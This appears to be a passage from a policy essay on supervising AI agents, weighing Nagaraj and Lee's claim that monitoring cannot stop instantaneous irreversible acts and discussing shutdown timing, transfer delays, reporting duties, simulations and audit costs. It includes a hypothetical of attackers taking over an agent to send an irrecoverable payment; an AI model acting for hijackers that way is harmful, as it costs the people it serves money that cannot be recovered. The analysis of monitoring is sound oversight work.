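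Nagaraj and Lee explicitly assume that the irreversible act takes no time and that nothing a monitor does while the agent is running can change how likely the act is. Their conclusion that monitoring cannot help follows almost directly from this assumption. The assumption is reasonable for an act that comes without warning, such as one mistaken payment by an agent that had been behaving normally.

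Nagaraj and Lee's assumption rules out the possibility that shutting down an agent lowers the risk. That is too strong for an agent that shows signs of trouble before it does harm. Suppose attackers take over an agent and need ten hours on average to make it send an irrecoverable payment, with the same chance of success in every hour. If a monitor notices after one hour and shuts the agent down, the payment goes out first in only about 10% of cases.

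Nagaraj and Lee accept that monitoring can help if the act takes time to complete. A bank that holds large transfers for an hour gives its monitors an hour to object. They count the delay as prevention because someone has to build it into the system beforehand. The label is fair, but the delay would do little good without monitoring.

The result also concerns the chance of a single irreversible act, while a macroprudential supervisor cares about how many firms suffer one. If a faulty update corrupts records at a thousand hospitals over a day, a quick warning could save most hospitals' records, though not those of the first one hit. If the fault spreads in 50 seconds, the warning would arrive too late and the supervisor would have to rely on limits already in place.

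### Which objections lose their force

Better observation is most useful in answering the objection that a central body would know too little. Officials could learn from contracts and logs which hospitals depended on which model, without understanding how any hospital works. The same records would help answer the objection that it is too early for rules, because officials could see what normal activity looks like before anyone had to define it. Both benefits depend on a reporting duty, since the companies that hold the data have no general obligation to share it.

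Copies and simulations partly answer the objection about forecasting. They can supply some of the experience that a young technology lacks and reveal a shared weakness before it causes harm, but they can't show how often real crises will occur. A simulated market also includes only the connections its designers thought of. The British committee that studied pension funds before the gilt crisis made a similar omission, leaving out some of the funds that later got into trouble.

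The cost of observing agents depends on how much data the supervisor collects. A provider can count its business customers cheaply, but an audit trail of everything agents do could cost more than the one for share trading, and the burden would be heaviest for small firms. Detailed logs could also make regulatory capture worse if only the AI companies had the skill to read them. A supervisor would therefore need its own engineers and the right to give outside researchers access to the data.

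Observation does little about irreversible harm that comes without warning, so that kind of harm calls for limits on what agents may do. Observation also can't settle what the supervisor should protect. Even if perfect data showed that an hour's halt would keep gloves in hospitals but leave food to spoil in supermarkets, officials would still have to decide whether to order it.
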